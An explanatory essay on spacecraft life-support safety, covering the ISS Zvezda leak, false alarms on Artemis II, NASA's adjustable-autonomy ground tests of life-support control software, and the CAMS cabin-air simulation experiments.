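In January 2026, NASA said the tunnel was "holding steady in a stable configuration" after more inspections and sealing, according to Behind the Black's *The leak in the Zvezda module on ISS has apparently been sealed*. On 1 May, after cosmonauts unloaded a Progress, Roscosmos noticed the pressure in the tunnel slowly falling again. Behind the Black's *Zvezda module on ISS is leaking once again* quotes a NASA spokesperson as saying that Roscosmos let the pressure fall while it measured the rate, then kept the tunnel at a lower pressure.

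### What the cracks mean

NASA and Roscosmos have access to much the same measurements but have drawn different conclusions from them. They have disagreed most about whether a small leak would give warning of a large one.

By the time of the 2021 audit, investigators had ruled out debris impacts as a cause, SpaceNews reported. But the cracks were in a part of the module that carries little stress, and NASA's structural models implied that they shouldn't have formed. Those models are therefore a weak basis for predicting how the cracks will grow.

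In September 2024 a joint commission of American and Russian advisers met in Moscow. SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S., Russia Disagree on Causes, Risks of Leaks on ISS* reports how its American chairman, the former astronaut Bob Cabana, described the two positions:

| | Roscosmos | NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Metal fatigue from tiny, repeated vibrations | Probably several causes together, including pressure, mechanical stress, stress left in the metal, material properties and the environment |
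| Danger | Catastrophic break-up of the tunnel isn't realistic | Catastrophic failure is possible |
| Continued operation | Safe | Not safe |

Cabana added that neither side could prove its case to the other's satisfaction.

That stalemate matters because the two sides' safety plans depend on different assumptions about how the cracks grow. NASA OIG reports in *NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024) that Roscosmos was confident it could monitor the leak and close the hatch before the rate became untenable. That plan works if the cracks grow gradually. If a crack can suddenly run through the metal, as NASA fears, the leak rate might stay small until moments before the tunnel fails, leaving nobody time to reach the hatch.

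The two agencies also hadn't agreed on what rate would be untenable, even after watching the leak for five years, so there was no set rate at which people would have to act. By contrast, engineers choose the alarm threshold for a rapid leak in advance, so the crew don't have to debate it while air is escaping.

The leak's history offers some support for both views. The tunnel has survived since 2019, and sealing has often slowed the leak, which fits the Russian view. But the rate rose by about half between February and April 2024, and new leaks have appeared since, so past experience does not guarantee that growth will stay gradual. In 2024 NASA raised the leak to the highest level in its risk system, scoring it five out of five for both likelihood and consequence. The same audit reports that officials from both agencies saw no immediate risk to the station's structure. These assessments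 are compatible if a failure seemed likely enough over the station's remaining years but not in the next few days.

By April 2026 the agencies were closer to agreeing on the cause. At a public meeting that month, Cabana said that specialists had identified two possible causes, fatigue from pump vibration and cracking caused by the environment, according to *Eliminating air leaks did not remove the problem of cracks*. Reducing a pump's vibration could slow fatigue, but it would do much less for cracking that depends on chemistry.

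Because the agencies couldn't agree on how serious the danger was, they took precautions. By late 2024 the crew were closing the hatch between the US and Russian segments whenever cosmonauts opened the tunnel to reach a Progress cargo ship, so that the US side would already be sealed off if the tunnel broke open. *ISS leaks among 50 'areas of concern' for astronaut safety* reports that NASA's astronauts stay on the US side during these periods, close to their escape vehicles.

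This precaution takes little effort and guards against a severe accident, so it makes sense even if Roscosmos is right that the accident won't happen. But it protects the cosmonauts less than the rest of the crew, because they have to work on the side with the cracks. The astronaut Michael Barratt called the arrangement "not a comfortable thing" and said that crews "perform as we are directed by both sides". Crews lead the response to a fire or a rapid leak. In this slow leak they could apply sealant and close hatches, but the evidence took weeks to collect and mostly reached people on the ground, who made the decisions.

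### Five people in the Dragon, 5 June 2026

In the first week of June 2026, while cosmonauts were working with cargo from a Progress, Roscosmos found that the leak had doubled to 0.9 kg a day and identified new suspect areas. According to Life.ru's *«Роскосмос»: На МКС загерметизировали одно место утечки воздуха «герметаллом»* (2026), Roscosmos said the crew had sealed one site with a compound called Germetall. Roscosmos then decided to make a more extensive repair on 5 June.

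The plan was to cut away a bracket so that the cosmonauts could inspect the metal behind it. NASA says in its account of the incident that this method could have increased the risk to the structure in that area. It therefore ordered five people to take shelter in the SpaceX Dragon capsule docked at the other end of the station. Jessica Meir, Jack Hathaway, Sophie Adenot and Andrey Fedyaev had arrived in that capsule, while the NASA astronaut Chris Williams had come on a Soyuz.

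At about 9:40 a.m. in Washington, the crew reported that they had closed the hatch to Node 2, the module where the Dragon was docked. They set up the capsule to communicate directly with the ground, and Meir confirmed that they had finished preparing to board. At about 10:30, Houston called off the sheltering. Spaceflight Now's *NASA crew briefly shelters inside Dragon capsule* (2026) quotes Houston's explanation that the Russians had "elected to perform measurements only today".

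The two other cosmonauts, Sergey Kud-Sverchkov and Sergey Mikayev, had stayed outside the Dragon to deal with the leak. Billings (2026) writes in *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station due to air leaks* that it was unclear whether Fedyaev had joined his crewmates in the capsule, although NASA's order included him.

The planned repair prompted the order to shelter more than the leak did. At 0.9 kg a day, the reserve time for the whole station would have been about 17 months, even if nobody added gas or closed the tunnel. That figure assumes a steady leak, but NASA was worried that cutting a bracket might turn a small crack into a large opening. The sheltering ended after 50 minutes because Roscosmos postponed the cutting. Nobody had shown by then that the structure was sound.

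Billings suggests the order may have come from a miscommunication between the two control centres. NASA's later account makes that less likely, since NASA named the operation it objected to. The two centres may still have coordinated badly. NASA hadn't announced the repair beforehand, and an agreed plan would not normally change from structural work to measurements after the crew had begun to shelter.

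Neither agency could directly override the other. Roscosmos manages the Russian modules, so NASA had no valve or software command that could stop the cutting. NASA could move the people it was responsible for and close a hatch between them and the work. It strongly supported the decision to pause, but didn't say whether its order had influenced Roscosmos.

The order to shelter separated Williams from his return vehicle, a Soyuz on the other side of a closed hatch. The other four crew members were next to theirs, a Dragon, but it had only four seats, so Williams would have had no proper seat if the crew had to leave. NASA had previously fitted a Dragon with makeshift seats for extra passengers, and using one would have been better than staying on a damaged station.

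The two agencies still described the danger differently in public. Axios' *Why the International Space Station keeps leaking* (2026) quotes Roscosmos as saying there was "no threat to crew safety or onboard systems". The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell told Billings that the crew were probably in no imminent danger, but that a small crack could suddenly become catastrophically bigger, which he considered unlikely but not impossible.

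### Whether the tunnel is still in use

Two weeks later, HVG's *Döntöttek az oroszok* (2026) reported that Russia had decided to close the leaking section permanently. In late October, Ars Technica cited two anonymous NASA officials on a possible end to the section's use, and Wicho's *Una pertinaz fuga de aire deja prácticamente fuera de servicio* (2026) described the docking port as practically out of service.

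On 29 October the head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, told reporters that the agency wasn't mothballing anything and was working as before, according to Kommersant. His deputy, Sergei Krikalev, had said that the tunnel was being held at 200 to 250 mmHg and that the port could still be used to refuel the station and adjust its orbit.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The pressure Krikalev gave is about a third of the station's, far too low for people to breathe ordinary air safely, so nobody can go through the tunnel to unload a Progress until someone raises it. The port may therefore still work for fuel and engine burns even if it is closed to the crew most of the time.

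Keeping the tunnel at low pressure should cut the leak to about a third of its former rate, because air escapes through a small crack roughly in proportion to the pressure behind it. It also reduces the load on the cracked walls by a similar amount. However, people have to restore the pressure before they can inspect or repair the cracks, which puts the full load back on the walls just as someone enters.

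NASA OIG warned in 2024 that permanent closure would leave the station with one fewer port for cargo and require more propellant to maintain its altitude and orientation. If Krikalev is right that refuelling and engine burns can continue, the present arrangement avoids some of these drawbacks.

Kommersant noted that the next Progress, due to launch on 24 November, would test the port in practice. A successful docking would show that the port still works but wouldn't settle the disagreement about the cracks. Controllers would still have to judge from the pressure record whether the cracks were growing, and both agencies would need to agree on how much growth was too much.

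## The cabin-leak warning on Artemis II, April 2026

On 2 April 2026, the crew of Artemis II received a warning that their cabin might be leaking. Reid Wiseman, Victor Glover, Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen were the first people to fly in NASA's Orion capsule. They had about 15 minutes to find out whether it was leaking before its main engine was due to send them towards the Moon, whereas controllers have spent seven years judging how dangerous the Zvezda leak on the space station is. The warning was false, but a real leak would have left the crew with far fewer options than a space station crew has.

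### One cabin and no lifeboat

Orion has a single cabin, so the crew can't shut a hatch between themselves and a leak, and they have no other vehicle to escape in. Tobias and McMillan estimate that a loss of pressure that would take 6.5 hours on the station would take less than ten minutes on Orion.

If the 6.5-hour leak takes the cabin from sea-level pressure to the station's 490 mmHg limit, the pressure initially falls by about 0.86 mmHg per minute, almost exactly the station software's threshold for a rapid depressurisation. In a cabin 2% of the size, the same hole would lower the pressure by about 43 mmHg per minute.

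The station's emergency masks, which are fed from gas bottles, would also soon overpressurise so small a cabin. Releasing 400 litres of oxygen from them would raise Orion's pressure by about 18 mmHg, some 50 times as much as it would raise the station's.

NASA has no plan to search for a leak on Orion. Unlike the station's software, Orion's adds gas during a leak, while the crew get into their spacesuits:

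1. The crew start putting on their suits immediately, and the software closes the valves that lead overboard.
2. As air escapes, the software adds oxygen to keep the crew's thinking clear.
3. When the pressure reaches 8 psi, the software feeds the leak to hold it there for up to an hour, while the crew finish suiting up and check the suits for leaks.
4. Once the crew have connected their suits to Orion's air system, the software stops controlling the cabin pressure and the cabin empties.

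The suits can then support the crew for up to six days, which is meant to be long enough to get home from the Moon.

The added oxygen is essential at 8 psi (about 414 mmHg). Ordinary air at that pressure would give an inspired oxygen pressure of only 77 mmHg ((414 − 47) × 0.21). Reaching the 127 mmHg that NASA specified for Gateway would take about 35% oxygen.

The hole in Tobias and McMillan's comparison would bring the cabin down to 8 psi in about 11 minutes, and feeding the leak to hold that pressure for an hour would use roughly 37 kg of gas. A hole twice the area would need twice as much, and beyond some size the supply couldn't replace the gas fast enough.

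Tobias and McMillan don't say whether the software stops feeding the leak automatically or waits for a command. This matters if one suit fails its leak check, because the crew would then want the tanks to maintain pressure for as long as possible.

### Fifteen minutes before the burn

The engine firing that sent Orion towards the Moon began at 7:49 p.m. Washington time and lasted nearly six minutes. Early reports disagreed about whether the message "cabin leak suspected" appeared before or after it. The Saudi newspaper Okaz put the alert minutes after the crew had passed the "point of no return". The headline of JOE.ie's *Artemis II crew received terrifying message* (2026) placed it as they crossed that point, but the article placed it before the engine firing.

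Aviation Week's *Artemis II Crew Conducts Translunar Injection Maneuver* (2026) reported a warning before ignition. Glover, the mission's pilot, recalled in October that it came 15 minutes before the burn, which would be about 7:34 p.m. (Dobrijevic, *'Cabin leak suspected'*, 2026). The accounts that put it afterwards are almost certainly wrong.

The crew and mission control checked the cabin's pressures and temperatures and found them normal, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. Judd Frieling, a flight director, called the warning a "false indication" and said, "We quickly knew that there was no leak." Hansen said that the crew had to consider whether they were losing air, which could have ended the mission early, and that Houston helped them sort it out.

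Mission control could help quickly because it also receives Orion's alarms. Smithsonian magazine's *It's Almost 'All Systems Go' for Artemis 2* describes a screen there that listed the capsule's caution and warning messages during a rehearsal. NASA (2026) reports that more than 300 people supported the flight from a separate room where engineers monitored the spacecraft.

The mission management team, a group of senior NASA officials on Earth, made the formal decision to go ahead with the burn. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 2* (2026) announced that the team had polled "Go" before the burn. It isn't clear whether the warning came before or after that poll. If it came after, nobody had to make a new decision to leave Earth orbit, and the flight controllers and crew only had to satisfy themselves that there was no reason to stop.

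### What five more minutes would have changed

Glover also said that getting the warning five minutes later could have changed everything. The most likely reason is that the crew and controllers would have had only ten minutes to rule out a leak before ignition.

The crew would have noticed a large leak within seconds, but a small one is much harder to rule out. If the cabin were losing 0.2 mmHg per minute and nobody added gas, the pressure would take about 28 hours to fall from sea level to 490 mmHg. After ten minutes it would have fallen by only 2 mmHg, which is hard to distinguish from the drop of about 2.5 mmHg caused by cooling the cabin by 1°C.

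Such a leak would have been much more dangerous after the burn. Before it, Orion's orbit brought the spacecraft back near Earth about once a day. The burn put Orion on a path around the Moon and back to Earth that required no other major engine firing, so calling the burn a "point of no return" is misleading. But the trip home would take eight days, two more than the suits can support. If the cabin had lost its air soon after the burn, the crew would have had to use the engine to shorten the journey.

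NASA could have called off the burn if doubts remained. That would have kept the crew close to Earth but delayed, or perhaps ended, the flight to the Moon because of a false alarm.

### How moving air can look like a leak

Aviation Week attributes the warning to recirculation of the cabin's air after the crew exercised. It doesn't explain how that could look like a leak, but a change in temperature or humidity is a plausible explanation. Exercise warms and moistens the air, and if the recirculation then cooled or dried it, the pressure would fall without any air escaping. At about 24°C, lowering the relative humidity from 60% to 50% reduces the pressure by about 2 mmHg.

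These changes happen quickly in a small cabin. If none of the heat went into the walls, a kilowatt of surplus heat would warm the station's air by 0.6°C in seven or eight minutes, and Orion's in about nine seconds. Removing heat at the same rate would cool the air just as fast. Harmless disturbances therefore look more like leaks in a small cabin, and real leaks are more urgent.

Berger (2026), in *As Artemis II zooms to the Moon*, reports that the cabin also cooled by about 10°F (5.6°C) at another point in the flight, after several heaters in the capsule's shell had been off. In a sealed cabin with no gas added, that would lower the pressure by about 14 mmHg. The drop would be slow, though, so an alarm that also measures the rate of fall need not go off.

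Humidity was slightly too low for the carbon dioxide removers, which work better in moister air. The crew and flight controllers adjusted both conditions. Engineers had set the limit from calculations and ground tests, and it now applied to a cabin where four people exercised, slept and preferred warmer air.

### Smoke alarm on the way home

On the second-to-last day, about 128,700 km from Earth, a smoke detector set off Orion's automatic fire response. The software shut down ventilation and power systems, according to SpaceQ's report on the crew's first news conference after landing. Some power presumably stayed on, since the crew could still study the spacecraft's data. They followed their training to use "no fast hands" and worked with mission control to reconfigure the systems. Wiseman called the moment "tense" until then, according to The Independent's *Artemis II astronaut describes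 ‘tense’ moment inside spaceship* (2026). Neither account mentions a fire or explains why the detector went off.

The crew can reasonably pause once the software has acted, because an ordinary electrical fire in weightlessness will probably go out without moving air and power. But a lithium-ion battery can keep burning with the fans stopped because, as Tobias and McMillan explain, it gives off its own oxygen and enough heat to sustain the reaction. Several devices on Orion use such batteries, so NASA gave the capsule a water-spray extinguisher. The crew need to find out quickly whether a battery is involved, even if they wait before touching the controls.

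The crew would also have to clean the air while still in the cabin. They would wear respirators with filter cartridges and fit a filter to the inlet of the cabin fan. After the worst fire that NASA designed for, the filter should take up to four hours to make the air safe enough to breathe for one hour. During that hour, the crew would change from respirators into spacesuits. They could travel home in the suits, but NASA would prefer them to vent the contaminated air into space, refill the cabin and take the suits off.

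The cleaning filter needs the cabin fan, which the software has stopped, so someone has to decide that the fire is out before restoring the airflow. Doing so too early feeds the fire, but waiting too long keeps them in smoke for longer.

### The alarm the crew chose not to obey

Another alarm woke all four astronauts in the middle of a sleep period. It indicated that Orion was leaking propellant, the fuel and oxidiser for its engines. The incident shows what happens when a crew distrust a procedure that calls for immediate action, although propellant isn't part of life support.

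Wiseman told the story in May, in CBS News' *Artemis crew tells kids at town hall*. He woke, looked at the display and recognised what he called a "run box warning", which means the crew must carry out the procedure for it at once. Hansen, who had been sleeping in front of the controls, said they needed to start the emergency response and began preparing to shut down the fuel system. Shutting it down would have saved the remaining propellant if the leak had been real.

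But the alarm kept coming and going instead of staying on as it normally would. The astronauts quickly discussed it and decided to hold off, because the procedure would have shut down the entire fuel system. They called this their toughest decision of the mission.

A faulty sensor or connection can cause an intermittent alarm, but so can a real reading that hovers around its limit. The flickering alone was weak evidence against a leak. *Scare on the Moon* reports that the crew also reviewed the spacecraft's data before ruling a leak out, which is a much better reason to ignore the procedure. Wiseman's lesson was that "many times, the most important thing is patience".

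The Space Review reports that Orion's propulsion system was leaking through its helium valves. The leak rate in flight was about ten times what NASA had seen on the ground, though still acceptable. This problem was separate from the cabin-leak warning, and no account gives it as the cause of the alarm. But a crew who knew about it had some reason to take the warning seriously.

NASA built Orion's displays to help the crew respond quickly. An alarm message links to an electronic procedure showing the urgent actions, so the crew don't have to search a manual. If the alarm is false, the link takes them to the wrong procedure just as quickly. Hansen had already begun to configure the system when the others noticed the flickering, and he could still stop. A procedure for shutting down propulsion should keep its early steps easy to reverse.

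None of the accounts includes how much sleep the crew lost. An alarm at night wakes everyone on a capsule because there is no other module to sleep in, and the crew must then assess it just after waking. Hansen was sleeping beside the controls, which saved time, but it meant the person best placed to act had just woken up.

### Where to set the limit

Howard Hu, who manages the Orion program, attributed some false alarms from environmental sensors to conservative limits. He said NASA would adjust the limits for Artemis III, Berger reports. Hu spoke on the flight's third day, before the smoke alarm, so his explanation doesn't cover every alarm on the mission.

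Conservative limits made sense for a first crewed flight because engineers had no record of people living aboard, and a missed leak could kill the crew. Starting with tight limits and loosening them later is also safer than finding out in flight that they were too loose.

A looser limit reduces protection against slow leaks more than against fast ones. If engineers raised the pressure drop that triggers an alarm from 2 mmHg to 5, the alarm for a leak of 43 mmHg per minute would sound only about four seconds later. For a leak of 0.2 mmHg per minute, the delay would be 15 minutes, which is how much time the crew had between the warning and the burn.

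Those 15 minutes matter a great deal just before a burn that commits the crew to eight days in space, but little for most of a flight, when a leak that small leaves many hours to respond. A single limit can't suit both situations well. Engineers could tighten it before major burns, but a false alarm would then be most likely when it could do the most harm to the mission.

Scheduling exercise and air recirculation well before a burn would avoid the disturbance and leave the alarm on. Station crews inhibit smoke detectors before dusty work, but inhibiting the leak alarm during exercise would be worse than rescheduling, because it would have left the crew without automatic leak detection shortly before they left Earth orbit.

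Better software might avoid some of the trade-off. The amount of gas in a cabin is proportional to its pressure divided by its absolute temperature, so software that tracked this ratio could ignore a pressure drop caused by cooling and detect a leak hidden by warming. But it would depend on a temperature sensor, which could fail or sit in a draught warmer or colder than the rest of the cabin, and it would also have to correct for humidity.

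Fewer false alarms would also make real ones easier to believe. The Artemis II crew were right to pause over the propellant alarm, but each false alarm gives a crew another reason to wait, and waiting is dangerous in a cabin that can lose a third of its air in under ten minutes. A crew unsure about a cabin leak can start putting on suits while they check the pressure, since suiting up is easy to reverse, but they can't hedge this way when a procedure shuts down their engines.

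Artemis III is a good flight for trying new limits because Orion will stay in low Earth orbit, where the crew can come home quickly if a limit proves too loose. Hansen advised its crew to learn the systems they would need to keep themselves going until they could regain contact with mission control. Houston helped resolve the leak warning and the smoke alarm, but a crew out of contact would have to decide for themselves whether such warnings were real.

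## NASA's ground tests of automated life support, 1997 to the early 2000s

The Artemis II crew stepped in when an alarm went off, but on a voyage lasting years, software would have to run life support for months while people repeatedly took over parts of it for cleaning, repairs and unexpected problems. Engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston tried this arrangement in two long ground tests. In 1997, their software moved oxygen and carbon dioxide for a crew of four in a sealed habitat. In 2001 and 2002, it ran equipment that purified wastewater to drinking quality.

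### Air from a wheat field

Two men and two women lived in the habitat for 91 days. Machines recycled the air for three of them, while wheat in a separate chamber took in carbon dioxide and gave off enough oxygen for the fourth. For parts of the test, an incinerator burned the crew's solid waste every four days. It used oxygen much faster than people do, and its exhaust supplied carbon dioxide for the wheat.

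The software drew oxygen from the plant chamber, sent it to the crew or stored it for the incinerator, and chose a source of carbon dioxide for the wheat. It ran around the clock for 73 days, according to Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1998), in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*.

In earlier tests, engineers had worked at the controls in two eight-hour shifts a day, or 112 hours a week. Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues (2002), in *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions*, report that the new software typically needed six to eight hours a week, plus six for each incineration and three for each planting and harvest. With an incineration every four days, that comes to about 17 to 20 hours a week, over 80% less than before. The comparison is rough because the earlier tests used different equipment.

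Engineers outside the habitat operated the controls. The crew inside spent about an hour and a half a day on maintenance and repair, with round-the-clock support from outside. The test therefore showed that software could save engineers' time, but it provided little evidence about how a crew would supervise the software themselves.

### Three layers of control

The software had three layers, which ran at the same time:

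- The planner worked out which tasks were needed and when.
- The sequencer broke each task into steps and chose steps that suited the current conditions.
- The skills were small programs that operated pumps and valves and read sensors.

Malin and Schreckenghost (2001), in *Adjustable Autonomy Testbed*, show how the layers stored oxygen for an incineration. The planner issued the task of accumulating oxygen. The sequencer began by emptying a buffer tank, stopping the oxygen transfer and issuing a message. It did this by activating skills that switched a pump on or off and closed a valve. It then kept checking the pressure in the storage tank. Once the tank was full, it recorded this and issued another message, and the planner could move on.

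Each layer reported failures to the one above. If a skill could no longer maintain its assigned condition, the sequencer tried another method. If every method failed, the sequencer put the equipment into a safe state, and the planner could make a new plan.

People could take over from any layer of the control software. An engineer could decide when to burn waste and leave the valves to the software, or operate a single valve while the planner went on scheduling. Engineers were not limited to choosing from options the software offered. But Dorais and colleagues write that manual commands still went through the control software, so a software crash would have cut off this route.

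### Taking over one part at a time

The engineers called this arrangement *adjustable autonomy*, meaning that a person or the software can change how much the software does while it is running. "Autonomy" here means the software's independence from people, not from Earth.

During the 1997 test, an engineer could switch off automatic control of oxygen alone, redirect the gas by hand without the software overwriting the commands, and then switch the automation back on. An engineer could also suspend a single procedure or a whole subsystem. One part of the equipment could therefore be at level 1 on the scale of automation described earlier while the rest stayed at level 4.

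*Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy* (Schreckenghost, 1999) lists four reasons people intervened: new or uncontrollable events, missing instruments, safety, and a preference for a different method. For example, people had to suspend automated control when someone entered the plant chamber, because the software might otherwise inject carbon dioxide.

The monitoring software ran separately from the control software, so it kept working when a person took over. It could still raise an alarm if the person made a mistake, and it kept the software's record of the equipment up to date.

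Returning control to the software is harder than taking it away, because the software may resume with wrong information about what the person has done. Kortenkamp, Schreckenghost and Bonasso (1998), in *Three NASA Application Domains for Integrated Planning, Scheduling and Execution*, give the example of a robot whose human partner has forgotten to secure a fastener. Their solution was to have the sequencer follow the person's work and check off each step without carrying out any steps itself.

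The software monitored data from two space shuttle flights, in November 1996 and February 1997, while astronauts checked the shuttle's robotic arm. It kept track of their progress even when data dropped out or they skipped a procedure. Because it only monitored, these flights did not test whether it could safely take control afterwards.

### A year of purifying water

The water-recovery test applied the same ideas to a larger system. *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery, 2003) describes software that handled about 200 sensors and devices in four subsystems. Microbes first broke down organic matter and ammonia. Membranes then removed salts, and an evaporator recovered more water from the leftover brine. A final stage cleaned the water with resin and ultraviolet light. Volunteers supplied urine and water from showers and handwashing, but no crew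 depended on the recovered water.

All four subsystems were running by January 2001, and the software controlled them until 15 April 2002. It ran unattended for 6,684 of the 6,768 hours in what Bonasso and colleagues call the test period, or 98.75%. The 6,768 hours equal 282 days, which matches the time from a restart of the test in March 2001 to its formal end on 25 December, so the figure probably doesn't cover the months before and after.

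Even when the system ran "unattended", an engineer checked it remotely every six hours, including at weekends, and could go to the laboratory to fix a problem. Staff also maintained the equipment and stopped it about 25 times because hardware had failed.

Dividing the system into four parts made these interruptions easier to manage. If the membranes stopped, the final stage ran out of water and the evaporator ran out of brine, so both went into standby. Meanwhile, the tank downstream of the microbes began to fill, and the software gradually slowed the tank's feed pump to a stop. Staff could also mark a subsystem as unavailable, and the others would redirect their water around it.

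### When the controls failed

The most damaging faults were in the control system. In spring 2000, when only the first two subsystems were running, a failing power supply began resetting the control computers. Each reset stopped the pumps that fed the microbes, which could survive only five or six hours without circulating water. The first reset happened after the last check of the night, at about 11 p.m., and staff arrived in the morning to find the colonies dead. Starting new ones took two weeks.

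The team assigned people to watch the system day and night. After more resets, they disconnected the automation and set the pumps by hand, because they thought a hardware failure was less likely than another failure of the controls. After engineers replaced the power supply, the team waited two weeks before switching the automation back on. They stopped the night shifts only after the software caught a real fault, a failed pump.

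The team could switch to manual control only because they had a way to run the pumps without the software, which a crew with only software switches would not have.

About every six weeks, a network fault corrupted data and stopped the sequencer. Unread messages then piled up on a server that all the programs shared, and after about an hour the server crashed, which stopped the skills too. The crash disabled all four subsystems, much as a fault in one shared command line shut down three station computers in 2007.

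When the software crashed, the pumps and valves stayed as it had last set them. In one crash, a pump emptied its tank and pushed air into the resin beds, which staff had to repack by hand. In another, the membranes drew in air at high pressure, which ruined them.

The engineers responded by adding a watchdog timer to the skills of each subsystem. If the skills received no message from the sequencer for five minutes, they put their subsystem into a safe state. This protected the equipment for the rest of the test. A five-minute delay is acceptable for a water tank but would be far too long for a large leak in a cabin as small as Orion's.

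The team also found memory leaks in all the software they had written, which meant the programs gradually used up the computers' memory. Ordinary testing had missed the leaks because they took weeks to cause trouble. Sensors also drifted, and the engineers replaced almost every computer in the control system. A test lasting a few days would have missed most of these problems.

### A shutdown that got in the way of maintenance

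The microbes complicated the override. They grew inside eight coils of thin tubing and gradually clogged them, so staff had to purge the tubes by hand. Purging lowered the pressure, and the software shut off the pumps as it would for a fault, because the sensors could detect the drop but not the reason for it.

At first, engineers disabled the shutdown command in the program's code before each purge and restored it afterwards. The low-pressure warning still appeared. The fix worked, but it required a programmer, and someone had to remember to restore the code.

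They then added a control labelled "Purge By Staff" to the main display. Selecting it suspended the shutdown for 20 minutes, after which the software restored it. People who inhibit a safety response may forget to restore it, and a time limit protects against that. The limit has to match the length of the job, because the shutdown could interrupt a 25-minute purge, while a five-minute purge would leave the tubes without automatic protection for another 15 minutes.

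*Using Discourse to Modify Control Procedures* (Bonasso, 2002) proposed a more flexible method. A person could type sentences telling the software which procedure to change, and have it delete the step that stopped the pump but keep the step that issued the warning. The software edited a copy of the procedure, so the person could restore the original later.

This would let a crew suspend an automatic response even if nobody had foreseen the need. But the original returned only when someone asked for it, so unlike the timer, the method did not protect against forgetting to restore it. Bonasso demonstrated the method on a laptop but did not run user trials. People who saw the demonstration found the structure of the procedures harder to learn than the conversation.

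### Restarting where the system left off

Restarting the whole system posed the same problem as returning one part to software control, because people might have moved valves while the software was off. The engineers therefore had the software save its state every 30 seconds. If the membranes had stopped 20 minutes into a phase of their cycle, the restarted software would read the saved state, check the valves and pumps, correct any that were set wrongly, set the phase timer to 20 minutes and continue.

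The software checked each device before sending a command, so it could skip steps that a person had already done. This relied on devices that could report their state. To save money, the team had bought pumps for the microbe tubes that didn't report their speed, so the software had to infer from the pressure whether a pump was running as commanded, which the engineers expected to take three to five minutes. The delay was harmless in this system, but in a faster one, a device without feedback could make handing back control dangerous.

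### When staff asked for more automation

By the middle of the test, the tubes were clogging so often that staff had to come in at night and on weekends to clear them with bursts of air. Tubes clogged when staff were late. The engineer responsible for the microbes asked whether the software could take over the clearing.

The control team wrote a scheduler that checked the tubes every hour, chose one based on its pressure and the time since it was last cleared, and increased its airflow. Staff could still set each tube's maximum pressure. By the end, the software was clearing one tube an hour, day and night, although a few tubes also needed manual help.

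A year earlier, the same project had disconnected the automation because people didn't trust it. They came to trust it mostly through experience. The software had caught a real fault, and in January 2001 the managers had kept someone on site overnight before allowing it to run unattended from February. The request is better evidence of trust than a survey would have been, because a failure in the work the staff were handing over could kill their microbes.

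### Knowing when to look

People who check a system only a few times a day can easily miss what happens between checks. For example, cleaning the membranes took at most four minutes, but the logs recorded data only every five minutes and therefore missed many cleanings. The engineers added a detector that used readings taken every 15 seconds and marked each cleaning in the log.

For most of the test, the software couldn't notify absent engineers of a problem, so they had to interrupt other work to check on the software. Schreckenghost and colleagues concluded that software should notify people according to their roles, and that the urgency of an event should determine how much it interrupts them. They also wanted displays to connect each automatic action with its purpose and result, and to use familiar names such as "blower valve" in place of codes such as "v0102".

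Such displays can help someone who rarely intervenes to catch up, but they can't replace practice at dealing with faults.

Engineers could watch the water system remotely but, for security reasons, could not command it. Schreckenghost and colleagues wanted future software to check who was allowed to send a command and to prevent people and software from sending conflicting commands. They were still designing this in 2002.

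### From the test chamber to the space station

Both tests involved slow processes and people who knew the software well, often because they had written it. The accounts describe no fire or rapid leak, so they leave open whether a tired crew could take over in an emergency. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Subramanian (2001), in *Distributed, Autonomous Control of Space Habitats*, write that the software performed well in routine situations but failed in those that nobody had coded for. In their view, one of the biggest open research issues was how a crew could safely work with software that their lives depended on.

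Space programs were slow to adopt such software. In most cases they considered intelligent control an unacceptable risk and did not fly it, according to *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems* by Freed, Bonasso and colleagues. A decade after the chamber test, controllers on Earth still sent most of the commands to the space station's life-support equipment, following written procedures, according to *Managing Life Support Systems Using Procedures* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost, 2007).

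Adjustable autonomy lasted longer as a way to automate those procedures. The 2007 paper proposed writing them so that software could help carry them out, with an adjustable amount of automation. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues tried this in a simulated lunar habitat, for both routine work and malfunctions (*Adjustable Automation for Lunar Habitat Control*, 2008). Gateway's designers also arranged control in a hierarchy, though that alone doesn't show they took the idea from these tests.

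On the station, the first obstacle to automation was that flight controllers wrote their procedures in Microsoft Word, with no connection to the station's data. *Adjustably Automated Ground Control Procedure Execution for ECLSS Systems* (Kortenkamp, Bell and Schreckenghost, 2012) describes software that links the two, so that controllers can see live readings alongside the instructions and routine procedures can be automated over time.

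## Laboratory experiments with a simulated cabin air system

The Cabin Air Management System (CAMS), a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life support, lets psychologists compare different ways of working. They can give dozens of people the same fault at the same point in a session and deliberately make the software's advice wrong. NASA's ground tests had too few supervising engineers for such comparisons, and those engineers had often written the software themselves.

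A decision aid usually made people faster and more accurate in these experiments. But the first time it gave a wrong diagnosis, between about a fifth and three-quarters of rested participants followed it, including some who had just opened the readings that contradicted it.

### A cabin on a screen

Sauer, Wastell and Hockey (2000), in *A conceptual framework for designing micro-worlds for complex work domains*, use CAMS to illustrate how to design a "micro-world", a controllable simulation that reproduces some of the complexity of a real job. CAMS grew out of European research on long missions. The European Space Agency supported Sauer's (1997) doctoral work, *Human Skill Maintenance in Complex Work Environments*, on how people keep complex skills during extended spaceflight. Sauer (1999) studied the same problem under long isolation and confinement in *Maintenance of complex performance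 during a 135-day spaceflight simulation*.

The simulated software normally keeps the cabin's air within set ranges. *Pattern Recognition of Momentary Mental Workload Based on Multi-Channel Electrophysiological Data* gives the ranges for one later version as 19.6 to 20.0% oxygen, 0.2 to 0.6% carbon dioxide, a pressure of 990 to 1,025 millibars and a temperature of 19.5 to 22°C. The upper limit for carbon dioxide equals about 4.5 mmHg, above NASA's limit of 3 mmHg, so the simulation's ranges don't show what is safe to breathe.

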